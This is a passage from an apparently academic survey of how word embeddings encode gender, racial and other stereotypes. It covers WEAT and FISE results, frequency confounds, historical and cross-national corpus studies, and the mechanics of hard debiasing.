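| Mathematics and arts, male or female words | 0.82 | 1.06 | 0.97 |
| Science and arts, male or female words | 1.47 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Mental and physical illness, temporary or permanent | 1.01 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| Young and old people's names, pleasant or unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 | −0.08 |

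The GloVe vectors matched the direction of every human result tested, with p-values from below 10⁻⁸ for the IAT's European American and African American names to 0.018 for mathematics and arts. In the Google News vectors, the effect for old people's names disappeared, and the effect for African American names shrank by more than half on the IAT's own list. Caliskan and colleagues attributed such differences to the smaller corpus, in which many of the names are rare. The results for careers, mathematics and science hardly changed.

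They also compared the vectors with employment and census figures. For each of 50 occupation words, they took its average cosine with eight female words, subtracted its average cosine with eight male words, and divided by the standard deviation of all sixteen cosines. The correlation between this score and the percentage of women in the occupation, in 2015 US government data, was 0.90. For first names that both sexes use, the correlation between the score and the percentage of women among people with the name, in the 1990 census, was 0.84.

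The correlation of 0.90 is strong evidence that the vectors reflect the real division of labour, at least for occupations that a single word can name. Caliskan and colleagues had to shorten "chemical engineer" to "engineer", and dropped occupations for which no such shortening worked. But the correlation doesn't measure whether the vectors get the size of the gap between women's and men's occupations right. It would be just as high if they doubled or halved the gap evenly, so it is compatible with the exaggeration that Ethayarajh and colleagues measured.

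### Why the subjects are words

Because the IAT tests people and the WEAT tests words, their effect sizes (d) measure different things. In the career and family row, the human d of 0.72 describes differences in reaction time and comes from about 39,000 people, while the vectors' d of 1.81 depends on the variation among eight male and eight female names. The two values therefore do not show that web text is two and a half times as biased as the people who took the test.

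Training also merges all the writers into one set of counts. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues compared this to knowing the average association across everyone who wrote the corpus, but not how much the writers differed. The writers were not a sample of any population, though the results suggested that Americans were over-represented. The p-value therefore measures only how often a different division of the same test words would produce an equally strong association. It doesn't show whether the result would hold for other words, another corpus or a second training run.

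The IAT is meant to measure associations that people may not admit to or notice, but a corpus contains open insults as well as unintended slights, so it is unclear what kind of attitude the vectors reflect. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) argues that the WEAT mixes explicit and implicit bias and so measures neither properly. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) adds that researchers first used the test to show that vectors reproduce IAT results, and only later to predict harm in applications, which requires separate evidence.

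### The choice of words

A test that depends on eight names and eight adjectives might give a different result with other words. Ethayarajh and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that the WEAT overestimates associations. They instead used a dot-product measure, the relational inner product association (RIPA), which needs no second list of target words. Unlike the effect size d, RIPA retains the strength of an association. But researchers still have to choose the word pairs that define the direction along which it measures association.

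Caliskan and colleagues could reply that they did not choose words to fit the vectors, because psychologists had drawn up the lists years earlier for a different purpose. Others have tried longer lists. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) replaced the short lists of attributes with large sets of emotion words from the LIWC, a dictionary for psychological text analysis, and again found European American names more pleasant than African American ones. It found no clear difference between men's and women's names. Charlesworth and colleagues (2021) tested more than 600 personality traits and 300 occupations in conversations, books, films and television for children and adults, and found gender stereotypes throughout.

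A program can also generate the tests. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018), an algorithm groups first names and finds the words associated with each group, without anyone naming a stereotype beforehand. Crowd workers confirmed that most of the associations it found in three published sets of vectors matched human stereotypes about race, sex, religion and age. The method can also help find stereotypes that a researcher would not think to test. An expert in the United States, for example, might never test Indian surnames for caste bias.

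Evidence from association tests is weaker for race than for gender, because names may not be reliable markers of race. *Anchoring race* (2026) compared several categories of names as racial markers and checked them against human ratings. Sub-Saharan African and European names gave more stable results than other categories, while American names, the kind used in the 2017 tests, generalised less well.

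A null result is even harder to interpret. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) notes that the WEAT can confirm a particular stereotype but cannot show that none exists, since another word list might reveal one. An algorithmic search checks more possibilities, so finding no stereotype is some evidence that none exists, but only for the groups whose names the program was given.

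### Rare names and common words

Word frequency is a more serious problem than the choice of lists. Training tends to place rare words near other rare words and common words near other common ones, regardless of meaning. People also use positive words more often than negative ones. A group whose names are rare in a corpus can therefore end up nearer to the unpleasant words even if the corpus contains nothing unpleasant about it.

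Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, showed how badly scores on the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) can mislead. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas and trained one word2vec model on a mixture from all the areas. They then continued training it separately on 500,000 tweets from each area and ran the WEAT for African American and European American names on each resulting set of vectors. Areas with higher scores also tended to show more anti-Black bias, both on the Implicit Association Test and in people's stated feelings (a correlation of 0.23 for each). Both correlations remained after controlling for poverty, education and population.

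The other three results, however, were the opposite of what was expected. Areas with higher scores showed less racial resentment in surveys, less opposition to affirmative action and less residential segregation. This was because Black names were rare on Twitter in areas where few Black people lived, and that rarity raised the score. After van Loon and colleagues controlled for how often Black names appeared relative to White ones, none of the links remained statistically significant, and the one with the IAT fell to 0.06.

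Word frequency also affects measures of gender bias. Valentini and Fernandez Slezak (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, trained vectors on a corpus whose words they had shuffled at random to destroy every real association. Common words still leaned male in both skip-gram and GloVe vectors, and rare words still leaned female in GloVe. A measure based on pointwise mutual information showed no clear dependence on frequency, although it leaned slightly male overall.

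Word frequency cannot easily explain the result for flowers and insects in the 2017 table, since "gladiola" and "zinnia" are rarer words than "fly" and "bee", and their rarity should have made the flowers seem less pleasant. Nor would it produce a correlation of 0.90 with employment figures unless the rarity of occupation words tracked the share of women very closely. Frequency could more easily explain the result for African American names. Caliskan and colleagues deleted several of those names because they hardly occurred in the corpus, and deleted as many European American names at random, which kept the lists equal in length but did not equalise their frequency. Using longer lists of emotion words does not solve this problem, because the names stayed rare. A convincing test would first match the two sets of names for frequency.

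### Unequal poles

Placing words on a line between two groups assumes that both ends are equally informative. *Whose Centre Holds?* (2026) questions this assumption for race. Writers often mention that a person is Black but leave whiteness unstated, so the white end of the line may represent people in general rather than white people. Ordinary words might then lie nearer to the white end even without any stereotype about either group.

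The WEAT is partly protected against this because it subtracts twice. Suppose European American names have cosines 0.05 higher than African American names with every other word in the vocabulary. The extra 0.05 applies to pleasant and unpleasant words alike, so it cancels in s. If all the names lie closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, that shift cancels when the program subtracts the scores for Y from those for X. A score for a single word, such as its position along g, has only one subtraction and keeps any general shift. The double subtraction cannot remove a shift that differs from word to word, such as the effect of frequency.

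### Race, gender and class together

A stereotype about Black women may not simply combine stereotypes about Black people and about women. To study such intersections, Charlesworth, Ghate and colleagues (2024) introduced the Flexible Intersectional Stereotype Extraction procedure (FISE) in *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings*. FISE starts with a list of occupations or traits and lists of words for each group. For each occupation or trait, such as "janitor", it computes the cosine with the words for men, women, White people and Black people. It then subtracts the figure for women from that for men, and the figure for Black people from that for White people. These two differences are the word's coordinates on a chart whose quarters represent White men, White women, Black men and Black women. The researchers count the words in each quarter and examine their qualities.

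They tested it first on 143 occupations with known workforces, then on 100 personality traits, for which no true answer exists. All figures in the table are percentages. The ranges for BERT cover three ways of extracting its vectors.

| Group | Occupations, US workforce | Occupations, GloVe (web) | Traits, GloVe (web) | Traits, GloVe (Wikipedia) | Traits, fastText (Wikipedia) | Traits, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
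| White men | 48 | 59 | 59 | 46 | 40 | 26–35 |
| White women | 37 | 20 | 30 | 21 | 24 | 45–61 |
| Black men | 10 | 12 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 2–9 |
| Black women | 5 | 9 | 5 | 23 | 21 | 6–19 |

Charlesworth and colleagues regard the occupation columns as a match because the difference between them fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). But the vectors assigned White women only 20 per cent of occupations, compared with 37 per cent in the workforce data. FISE chose the right combination of race and gender for 57 per cent of individual occupations and for 69 per cent of those with a clear majority of one group, so the method is more reliable for broad patterns than for single words.

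The traits bear on whether writers treat men as the default. If writers picture a man when they write about a person in general, then words such as "person" and common adjectives such as "friendly" and "smart" should lie closer to words for men. The web column fits this prediction, with 59 per cent of the traits associated with White men and 5 per cent with Black women. The traits near White men were also about five times as common in everyday English.

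Word frequency could also explain that last detail. Valentini and Fernandez Slezak found that GloVe associates common words with men even when trained on shuffled text, so it would tend to place common adjectives near men whatever people wrote. The figure for Black women is low in only one set of vectors and is above 20 per cent in both Wikipedia columns. White men come first in all three static columns, which is better evidence of a default than the 59 per cent figure alone.

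Class had the largest effect on how positive the traits were. After the researchers evened out the number of traits in each of the four groups, 78 per cent of the traits near "White" and "rich" were positive, compared with 21 per cent of those near "Black" and "poor". The differences by race and gender were much smaller, with 56 per cent of traits positive for White men and 48 per cent for Black women.

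### Religion and disability

The evidence about other protected groups is thinner. The automatic search found religious stereotypes, but the analogies Manzini and colleagues published about Jews, Muslims and Christians are uneven evidence. When Nissim and colleagues reran the queries, "terrorist" ranked at or near the top for one analogy about Muslims, but "warzone", the published answer to another, ranked thousands of places down. For race, Bolukbasi and colleagues projected occupations onto the difference between the vectors for "minorities" and "whites". "Parliamentarian" and "lawyer" fell towards "whites", while "butler" and "footballer" fell towards "minorities". They offered this as an illustration, and it depends on a single word pair, which their own work on gender had shown to be risky.

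The closest result on disability is the 2017 table's row on mental and physical illness, which links mental illness with words such as "fleeting" and physical illness with words such as "chronic". The words for mental illness are "sad", "hopeless", "gloomy", "tearful", "miserable" and "depressed". Most of these describe moods that anyone can have, so the test provides little evidence about how text portrays people with a psychiatric diagnosis. It does not cover deaf people or wheelchair users at all. FISE does not depend on first names and can use any group that has a label, but some labels are ambiguous, such as "Black" and "White", which are also colours, and others, such as "impoverished", are rare.

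### Languages other than English

Puttick and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of bias tests in European languages other than English. Nearly all adapted methods designed for English, and translating the word lists was often not enough. The Dutch study had to change some lists because certain words had no meaningful translation. Stereotypes also vary. Names that signal African American identity mean little in a French corpus, and lists from the United States omit groups that French speakers stereotype.

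Grammatical gender causes a deeper problem in languages such as German and Italian, where every noun has a gender, including nouns for objects, and the words around it change to agree. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) report in *Is She Even Relevant?* that Gonen and colleagues found that German and Italian nouns for objects lie closer together when they share a gender than the same pairs do in English. A gender direction in such a language therefore mixes grammar with social meaning. Klein and colleagues also describe a study which found that German job titles with the feminine ending "-in" lie closer to words for women in every profession, including those that employ both sexes equally. A WEAT on these titles would indicate bias even if German speakers held no stereotypes about the professions. Zhou and colleagues tried to solve this by computing one direction from nouns for objects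 and a separate one from words such as "man" and "woman".

### Contextual models

A contextual model's vector for "nurse" depends on the sentence around it, so researchers must choose a sentence to put the word in. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), from 2019, inserts the test words into simple sentences and applies the WEAT to vectors for the whole sentences. Tan and Celis preferred to use the vector of the word itself, because the rest of the sentence could mask a bias.

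Other tests use the model's predictions instead of its vectors. Kurita and colleagues hid the first word of a sentence such as "he is a programmer" and compared the probabilities that BERT gave to "he" and "she". They then hid the occupation as well to measure BERT's general preference for one pronoun, and corrected for it. If "he" is six times as likely as "she" with "programmer" and three times as likely without it, only the remaining factor of two is attributed to "programmer". Nangia and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The models they tested gave higher likelihoods to the stereotyped versions for race, gender, religion and social class.

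In the FISE table, White men are associated with the most traits in every static set of vectors, but White women are associated with the most in BERT. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that a model that processes "rich" and "woman" in the same sentence may encode the combination as unusual, but they did not test this.

Context should correct a stereotype when the sentence contradicts it. To test this, Klein and colleagues trained a Dutch BERT model from scratch and saved copies during training. For each copy, they fitted a boundary between the contextual vectors of male and female words. Gender became clearly separable at around the 20th pass through the training text. They also gave the model short sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber") and checked which side of the boundary the occupation's vector fell on.

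The vector for the occupation often stayed on the stereotypical side of the boundary despite the pronoun. Job titles that Dutch speakers use for both sexes fell on the male side even when the sentence was about a woman. Dutch makes this a demanding test because "zij" can also mean "they", although the singular verb "is" shows that it means "she" here. The test covered only a small set of similar sentences and one boundary in the vector space, so the model may still represent the woman's sex elsewhere in its vectors.

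## Word vectors trained on the texts of particular periods and countries

Vectors trained on a single corpus reflect only how its writers used words, so researchers train separate vectors on text from each decade, country or genre to see how usage differs. They measure the same association in each set of vectors, then compare the results with outside figures such as census data.

Because training starts from random values, researchers cannot compare two separately trained sets of word vectors entry by entry, but they can check whether "nurse" lies closer to "she" than to "he" in both. In *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022) reviewed studies that retrained their vectors on resampled text, and found most results stable. In one study, "boyish" leaned male in all 25 sets of vectors, but always less than "tough guy" did.

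If the vectors match the outside figures, the text may reflect real differences between groups. Writers may be exaggerating those differences if the gap is wider in the vectors than in the figures. The text may also help maintain these differences by shaping what readers expect of women or immigrants. These explanations are compatible, but each needs its own evidence.

### A century of American occupations

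Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, used a set of word2vec vectors for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. Other researchers had trained these vectors on a mixture of Google Books and the Corpus of Historical American English, balanced by genre. Garg and colleagues used the Google News vectors for recent text, and trained GloVe vectors on 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005.

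They averaged the vectors of 20 men's words, such as "he" and "uncle", into one vector m, and did the same with women's words to get f. With every word vector w rescaled to length 1, the lean of a word is

lean of w = |w − m| − |w − f|

where |w − m| is the straight-line distance between the two vectors. A positive lean means that the word lies closer to the women's words. In the invented corpus from the first section, "nurse" lies 0.53 from "he" and 0.25 from "she", so its lean is +0.28. Garg and colleagues found that using cosines instead made almost no difference to their results.

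They compared these leans with US census figures, subtracting the percentage of men in each occupation from the percentage of women. In the Google News vectors, this difference explained half the variation in lean across 66 occupations. In GloVe vectors from web text, it explained only 15 per cent, a correlation of 0.39. Caliskan and colleagues had reported a correlation of 0.90 for vectors from web text, using other occupations and a different score, so the strength of the match depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

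For the historical vectors, Garg and colleagues fitted a separate straight line for each decade, using about 70 occupations. The last column of the table shows the value of each line when extended to an occupation with no men.

| Decade | Variation explained | Lean at 50% women | Lean at 100% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910s | 23% | −0.042 | −0.018 |
| 1930s | 29% | −0.031 | −0.002 |
| 1950s | 21% | −0.049 | −0.024 |
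| 1970s | 18% | −0.034 | −0.016 |
| 1990s | 12% | −0.028 | −0.013 |

In every decade, occupations with more women lay closer to the women's words. A single line fitted to the whole century explained 24 per cent of the variation, compared with 30 per cent when Garg and colleagues adjusted it for each decade. They concluded that a given lean towards women's or men's words corresponds to roughly the same share of women in any decade, which makes comparisons over time possible. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average lean of occupations moved steadily towards zero as women entered more of them.

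This supports the view that the text reflects real differences, at least for averages. The text is a much less reliable guide to single occupations, since most of the variation between them remains unexplained. Women's entry into the workforce also doesn't explain the whole trend. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, the lean of an evenly split occupation shrank from −0.049 to −0.028, even though its share of women stayed at half.

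### Leans beyond the workforce figures

An evenly split occupation leaned towards men in every decade, and even an occupation made up entirely of women would have done so. If the books only reflected who did each job, the evenly split occupation should have had a lean of about zero. Garg and colleagues describe this lean towards men as an additional bias against women.

The extra male lean may come partly from the measure, which, like other scores for single words, does not cancel a general shift towards men's words. It also disappears in some of the modern vectors. According to the fitted lines, an occupation has no lean in the Google News vectors when about 58 per cent of its workers are women. The figure is 50 per cent for the vectors from web text and 27 per cent for those from Wikipedia and newswire text. On this test, Google News slightly exaggerates men's presence at work, while Wikipedia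 and newswire text exaggerate women's.

Garg and colleagues' other test of exaggeration avoids this problem because a general shift does not affect it. They took the crowd workers' ratings of occupations that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected, and kept the 44 occupations with census figures. For each occupation, they calculated how far its lean in the Google News vectors and its rating each departed from the value predicted from its census figures. The two sets of departures correlated at 0.81. When they used the ratings and the census figures together to predict the lean, the ratings remained a strong predictor and the census figures did not significantly improve the prediction.

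So the vectors follow people's beliefs about occupations more closely than they follow the workforce. This is good evidence that the news text contains stereotypes as well as facts, but part of the agreement between the vectors and the crowd workers may come from how the census data was matched to words. The census counts people in official job categories, which Garg and colleagues matched to words by hand, whereas the crowd workers and the vectors both dealt with words. A poor match would push the crowd workers' rating and the vectors' lean away from the census figure in the same direction. Some of the largest departures from the census also do not fit a stereotype. "Nurse" and "housekeeper" leaned further towards women than their workforces predicted, but so did "sailor" and "judge". "Secretary" leaned further towards men, possibly because news reports use the word for cabinet ministers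 as well as office staff.

When word vectors are more biased than the census figures would suggest, this test also cannot show whether the excess comes from the writers or from training. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that training can nearly double the bias of stereotyped words relative to the text.

### Changing descriptions of women and Asian Americans

Garg and colleagues could not check adjectives against census figures, so they used old surveys. In 1977 and 1990, psychologists had asked people how strongly they associated 300 adjectives with men or women. Garg and colleagues dropped 70 that were too rare in the historical text. For the other 230, the survey answers explained less than a tenth of the variation in how far the vectors for the same decades leaned towards men or women, a statistically significant but weak match. To check adjectives associated with Chinese people, they used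 surveys of Princeton students from 1933, 1951 and 1969. Changes in the students' answers between 1933 and 1969 explained 47 per cent of the changes in the vectors, though this comparison involved at most twelve words.

The table gives the five adjectives that leaned most towards women (compared with men) and towards Asian surnames (compared with White ones).

| Decade | Women | Asian surnames |
|---|---|---|
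| 1910s | charming, placid, delicate, passionate, sweet | irresponsible, envious, barbaric, aggressive, transparent |
| 1950s | delicate, sweet, charming, transparent, placid | disorganized, outrageous, pompous, unstable, effeminate |
| 1990s | maternal, morbid, artificial, physical, caring | inhibited, passive, dissolute, haughty, complacent |

Words for competence, such as "logical" and "intelligent", were strongly associated with men in the 1960s and slightly less so in each later decade. At that rate they would have become neutral shortly after 2020. Words for physical appearance showed no significant change. The rankings of individual words are noisy. "Hysterical" was among the five adjectives most associated with women in the 1920s and outside the top hundred by the 1990s, yet in the Google News vectors it is more strongly associated with women than "emotional" is.

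Garg and colleagues also looked for decades in which the whole pattern of adjectives changed abruptly. For women, they found the largest break between the 1960s and the 1970s, and they connected it with the women's movement. But when they repeated the analysis in their appendix, using vectors trained on the same books by a different method, the largest break fell between the 1970s and the 1980s. For occupations, the largest break with the word2vec vectors was later still, between the 1980s and the 1990s. The evidence that descriptions of women changed is therefore much stronger than the evidence for when they changed.

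The associations of Asian surnames changed abruptly between the 1950s and 1960s and again between the 1970s and 1980s. Garg and colleagues link these changes to immigration after a 1965 change in the law and to a second generation growing up. Words for outsiders, such as "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel", became steadily less associated with Asian surnames over the century, except around the Second World War. Several of the words that replaced them, such as "passive" and "inhibited", match a later stereotype of Asian Americans. The 20 surnames are mostly Chinese, and the books do not mark whether a person named "Wong" or "Chen" lived in the United States or China. Some of the change may therefore reflect American views of China rather than of Asian Americans.

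Word vectors trained on newspapers have revealed changes for other groups. In the *New York Times* from 1988 to 2005, words for Islam were consistently closer to words for terrorism than words for Christianity were, and the gap grew after the attacks of 1993 and 2001. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* uses vectors for each year of the same newspaper. In 1986, the words nearest to the average vector for its LGBTQ terms included "promiscuity", "bestiality" and "pornography", while in 2015 they included "equality" and "couples". The amount of change depends on the label, since the associations of "homosexual" changed much less than those of "gay", and "bestiality" was still among the words nearest to "homosexual" in 2015.

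Jones and colleagues found that stereotyped associations generally weakened in English-language books published between 1800 and 1990. Durrheim and colleagues note that the link between women and homemaking did not weaken, even though women's education and employment changed greatly. This suggests that associations in text do not simply reflect the facts.

### Stereotypes in about 80 languages

Napp (2023), in *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, found stronger stereotypes in the languages of countries with greater gender equality, the opposite of what we would expect if text recorded women's position in society. The study used published fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia for 82 languages and on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, for 75. Napp translated the American word lists about career and family, mathematics and liberal arts, and science and arts, then scored each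 language with a version of the WEAT that preserves the strength of an association. Each language was assigned to the country whose residents contributed most to its Wikipedia.

Stereotypes were on average twice as strong in the languages of OECD countries, most of which are rich, as in other languages. In the Common Crawl vectors, the career and family score was 0.042 for English, which Napp assigned to the United States, and −0.003 for Bengali, assigned to Bangladesh. Across 63 countries, a rise of one standard deviation in national income per person went with a rise of 0.54 standard deviations in the combined stereotype score. The same rise in individualism, which Napp measured with the psychologist Geert Hofstede's index, went with a rise of 0.67. When Napp included income and individualism in the same analysis, only individualism remained significant.

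Women's participation in the labour force had no consistent relation to the scores, so if the text reflects real differences between men and women, they must be of another kind. Earlier studies had found that men and women differ more in personality, tastes and choice of occupation in rich, individualistic countries, a pattern known as the gender equality paradox. Napp suggests that the text may reflect those differences. People in such countries may also be quicker to interpret behaviour as a free choice. If a woman spends more time with her children than her husband does, they may attribute it to her nature, while people elsewhere may attribute it to custom.

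The result might also come from the method. The word lists describe American stereotypes, which other societies may not share, and grammatical gender can distort the WEAT, as *A World Full of Stereotypes?* also notes. Rich countries produce more web text, and vectors from a small corpus may miss associations that a larger one would reveal. Napp found similar results with other word lists, with controls for grammatical gender and language family, and among OECD countries alone. These checks make it less likely that the method alone explains the result. But the scores from Wikipedia and Common Crawl correlated at only 0.59, so the position of any one language is uncertain.

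### English tweets and gender gaps

Restricting a study to one language avoids translation. In *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019) trained separate word2vec vectors on English tweets from 2018 for each of 99 countries, the 50 US states and Washington, D.C. They calculated how far themed lists of words, such as words about government, leaned on average towards women or men, and compared the results with official statistics on gender gaps.

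Government words leaned further towards women in countries where women held more political power, and explained 28 per cent of the variation in the World Economic Forum's index of political empowerment. They explained only 3 per cent for educational attainment and for health. One would expect this difference if people tweet about the ministers they have. In the United States, words such as "dangerous" and "toxic" leaned further towards women in states where women earned less relative to men, and explained 51 per cent of the variation in relative earnings. Friedman and colleagues suggest that men assert dominance where they feel their masculinity is under threat, but did not measure such feelings or control for other differences between states.

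The study compared many word lists with 23 statistics, so some matches would arise by chance. Four random lists never explained more than 9 per cent, which is some reassurance, but four is a small number for such a check. The program also used a fifth of the countries or states to choose the most predictive words from each list, then included those same places in the final calculation. When it used all the states to choose the words, the result for threatening words rose from 51 to 61 per cent, which shows how much this kind of selection can inflate a match.

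### School textbooks

Textbooks show more directly what a society teaches its children. Crawfurd, Saintis-Miller and Todd (2024), in *Sexist textbooks*, collected 1,255 English-language schoolbooks from 34 countries, mostly from the websites of education ministries. The books contained 178,142 male nouns and pronouns and 82,113 female ones. In word2vec vectors trained on the whole collection, words about home and appearance were closer to the female words, and nearly all the words about work and achievement were closer to the male ones. "Leader", "authority" and "powerful" leaned furthest towards men, and "wedding", "slim" and "cousins" furthest towards women.

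Only ten countries had the 1.5 million words that the researchers considered necessary for reliable vectors, so they mostly compared regions and income groups. Words for achievement were more strongly associated with men in South Asian books than in those from Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The association of women with home and appearance was strongest in the poorest countries, which seems to conflict with Napp's result for career and family. The two studies used different word lists, countries and, most importantly, texts, since a government-approved English textbook may differ greatly from a country's websites. Neither result supports a general rule about wealth and stereotypes.

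To compare individual countries, Crawfurd and colleagues used a simpler measure than word vectors, the percentage of gendered words that were female. After controlling for national income, an increase of one standard deviation in any of three indices of women's rights and girls' education was associated with an increase of 4.0 to 5.7 percentage points in this measure. Women therefore appear more often in the textbooks of countries with better laws for women, but this does not show that those books stereotype them less.

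### Happiness in films and books

*The Cinderella Complex* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) used word vectors to track the feelings of fictional characters. The vectors were trained on Google News, not on the stories themselves. Xu and colleagues gave every word a happiness score based on its position between words for happy and unhappy, then added up the scores of the words around a character's name as the plot advanced. In a synopsis of *Cinderella*, Ella's happiness rises when she appears with the prince, while his changes much less.

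They found the same imbalance on average across 6,087 film synopses, 1,109 scripts and 7,226 books. When a man and a woman appeared together, the woman's score rose more than the man's. Men's names also had more verbs around them. However, the scores could be skewed because the Google News vectors contain gender stereotypes. If words used mainly about women, such as those for weddings, lie near "happy" in these vectors, women could score as happier in romantic scenes for reasons unrelated to the story.

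Xu and colleagues also examined whether audiences favour films with this pattern. Films in which women's happiness rose more in men's company had slightly higher ratings and more votes on IMDb, while films in which men's happiness rose more had lower ratings and fewer votes. If producers respond to ratings, this could help such stories persist. But all the factors in the analysis combined, including the sex of the main character, explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in ratings and 5 per cent of that in votes.

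### Whose writing the corpora contain

Each of these corpora represents its writers, and perhaps the editors or officials who approved it, better than it represents a nation. The historical vectors come largely from published books, some from outside the United States. Garg and colleagues warn that text from 1910 may not fully reflect popular attitudes of the time. If the mix of authors changed over the century, for example because more women published, the vectors would change even if no individual writer's views did.

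In the international studies, the choice of language affects whose writing is included. In many of the 99 countries in Friedman and colleagues' Twitter data, people who tweet in English are probably a minority with more education or more foreign contacts than average. The data include only 98,000 tweets from Mauritius, compared with a sample of 10 million from the United Kingdom. Napp treats English as American, although people in many countries write it. *Quantification of Gender Bias and Sentiment Toward Political Leaders* ties text more closely to a place by using vectors from three-year blocks of Kenya's *Daily Nation* between 1998 and 2019, without articles by foreign agencies such as Agence France-Presse. However, it covers only the writing of one newspaper's staff.

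The best-known study of a century of American stereotypes, by Garg and colleagues, has no results for Black Americans, the group at the centre of the country's history of racial discrimination. The researchers left this group out because they identified ethnic groups by surname, and the most common surnames of Black and White Americans are almost the same.

### Cause and effect

A correlation between text and society would look much the same whether society influenced the text or the text influenced society. When women enter an occupation, writers have more women in it to describe, but stories about these women may also encourage others to enter it. The women's movement could also have changed both hiring and writing without either affecting the other. Finer timing might help separate these possibilities, but vectors for whole decades are too coarse to show whether writing changed a few years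 before or after employment did. Napp found that stereotypes today are also related to countries' wealth in 1960 and 1970, which suggests a long-standing pattern but does not show what produced it.

Testing the claim that text helps to maintain stereotypes therefore requires experiments that change what people read. Crawfurd and colleagues cite one from Bangladesh, in which researchers gave children stories written to avoid gender stereotypes. The children became more likely to agree that boys and girls should both do chores, play football and do the same things when they grow up. This is direct evidence that stories can change children's stated attitudes, which the correlations could not provide. The experiment did not involve word vectors, so it cannot show how much the vectors would differ for a given change in attitudes.

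## Experiments that try to remove the stereotypes

Debiasing means changing vectors, training text or a model to reduce stereotyped associations. The 2016 paper that introduced the gender direction also introduced a way to remove it, now called hard debiasing. Most later methods extend hard debiasing or are meant to fix its failures.

### Hard debiasing step by step

The method removes gender only from words that are neutral by definition, so Bolukbasi and colleagues first had to separate these from gendered words. They used dictionary definitions to pick 218 words that refer to one sex, then trained a linear classifier on them to find others among the 3 million Google News entries. They ended up with 6,449 gendered words and treated the rest as neutral. They admit that the choice is partly subjective, since nursing is neutral as a profession but only women nurse babies. Schmidt, who had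 found the problem independently, proposed removing gender from the whole vocabulary.

The program finds the gender direction g from ten word pairs, as described earlier. It then neutralises each neutral word by subtracting the part of its vector w that lies along g and rescaling the rest to length 1:

new w = (w − (w · g) g) / |w − (w · g) g|

Suppose vectors have three entries and the gender direction g is (1, 0, 0), so only the first entry holds gender, and positive values mean female. "Nurse" is (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). Subtracting the gender part leaves (0, 0.48, 0.64). This vector has length 0.8, and dividing it by 0.8 gives (0, 0.6, 0.8).

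This step alone does not place "nurse" midway between "she" and "he", because the two pronouns also differ in ways that g does not cover. If "she" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "he" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0), the neutralised "nurse" is now closer to "he". In the real vectors, "babysit" was much closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather", by more than other gender pairs would suggest. The last step, equalising, therefore makes the two words in a pair identical except for gender. Let v be the average of the pair's vectors without its gender part. Then

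new "she" = v + √(1 − |v|²) g

new "he" = v − √(1 − |v|²) g

In the example, v is (0, 0.7, 0), so the new vectors are (0.714, 0.7, 0) and (−0.714, 0.7, 0).

| Stage | Cosine of "nurse" with "she" | Cosine of "nurse" with "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| After neutralising | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| After equalising | 0.42 | 0.42 |

After both steps, every neutral word is equally close to both members of any equalised pair. But equalising also removes useful distinctions. English speakers can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" one, and a program that predicts text must reflect this difference. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offered a milder version, soft debiasing, which applies one transformation to all the vectors. This shrinks the gender part of the neutral words while keeping the dot products between words close to their original values, but it removed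 fewer stereotypes than the two-step method.

In a test of hard debiasing, crowd workers rated 150 new analogies generated for "she" and "he". After debiasing, the share that at least half the workers judged stereotyped fell from 19 to 6 per cent, while the number judged appropriate stayed about the same. For "he is to doctor as she is to", the answer changed from "nurse" to "physician". The vectors did about as well as before on standard tests of word similarity and analogies.

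The drop in stereotyped analogies was almost guaranteed. After equalising, the difference between "she" and "he" lies exactly along the gender direction g, and neutral words have no component along g, so the scoring formula can no longer give a pair of neutral words a score above zero. The test shows that the method works as specified, but not whether stereotypes remain elsewhere in the vectors.

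### Confining gender to one entry

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, raised two objections to hard debiasing. Any mistake in sorting the vocabulary carries over into the vectors, and some fields, such as medicine and social science, need the gender information that the method deletes. Their alternative, GN-GloVe, keeps that information in the last entry of each vector and tries to keep it out of the others. Training minimises

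J = J(G) + 0.8 J(D) + 0.8 J(E)

J(G) is GloVe's usual fitting error. J(D) falls as the last entries of words such as "father" and "mother" move apart. J(E) penalizes gender in the other entries of neutral words. For each neutral word, it squares the dot product of those entries with a gender direction, which the program re-estimates from word pairs at the start of every pass through the data. A user who wants neutral vectors can drop the last entry.

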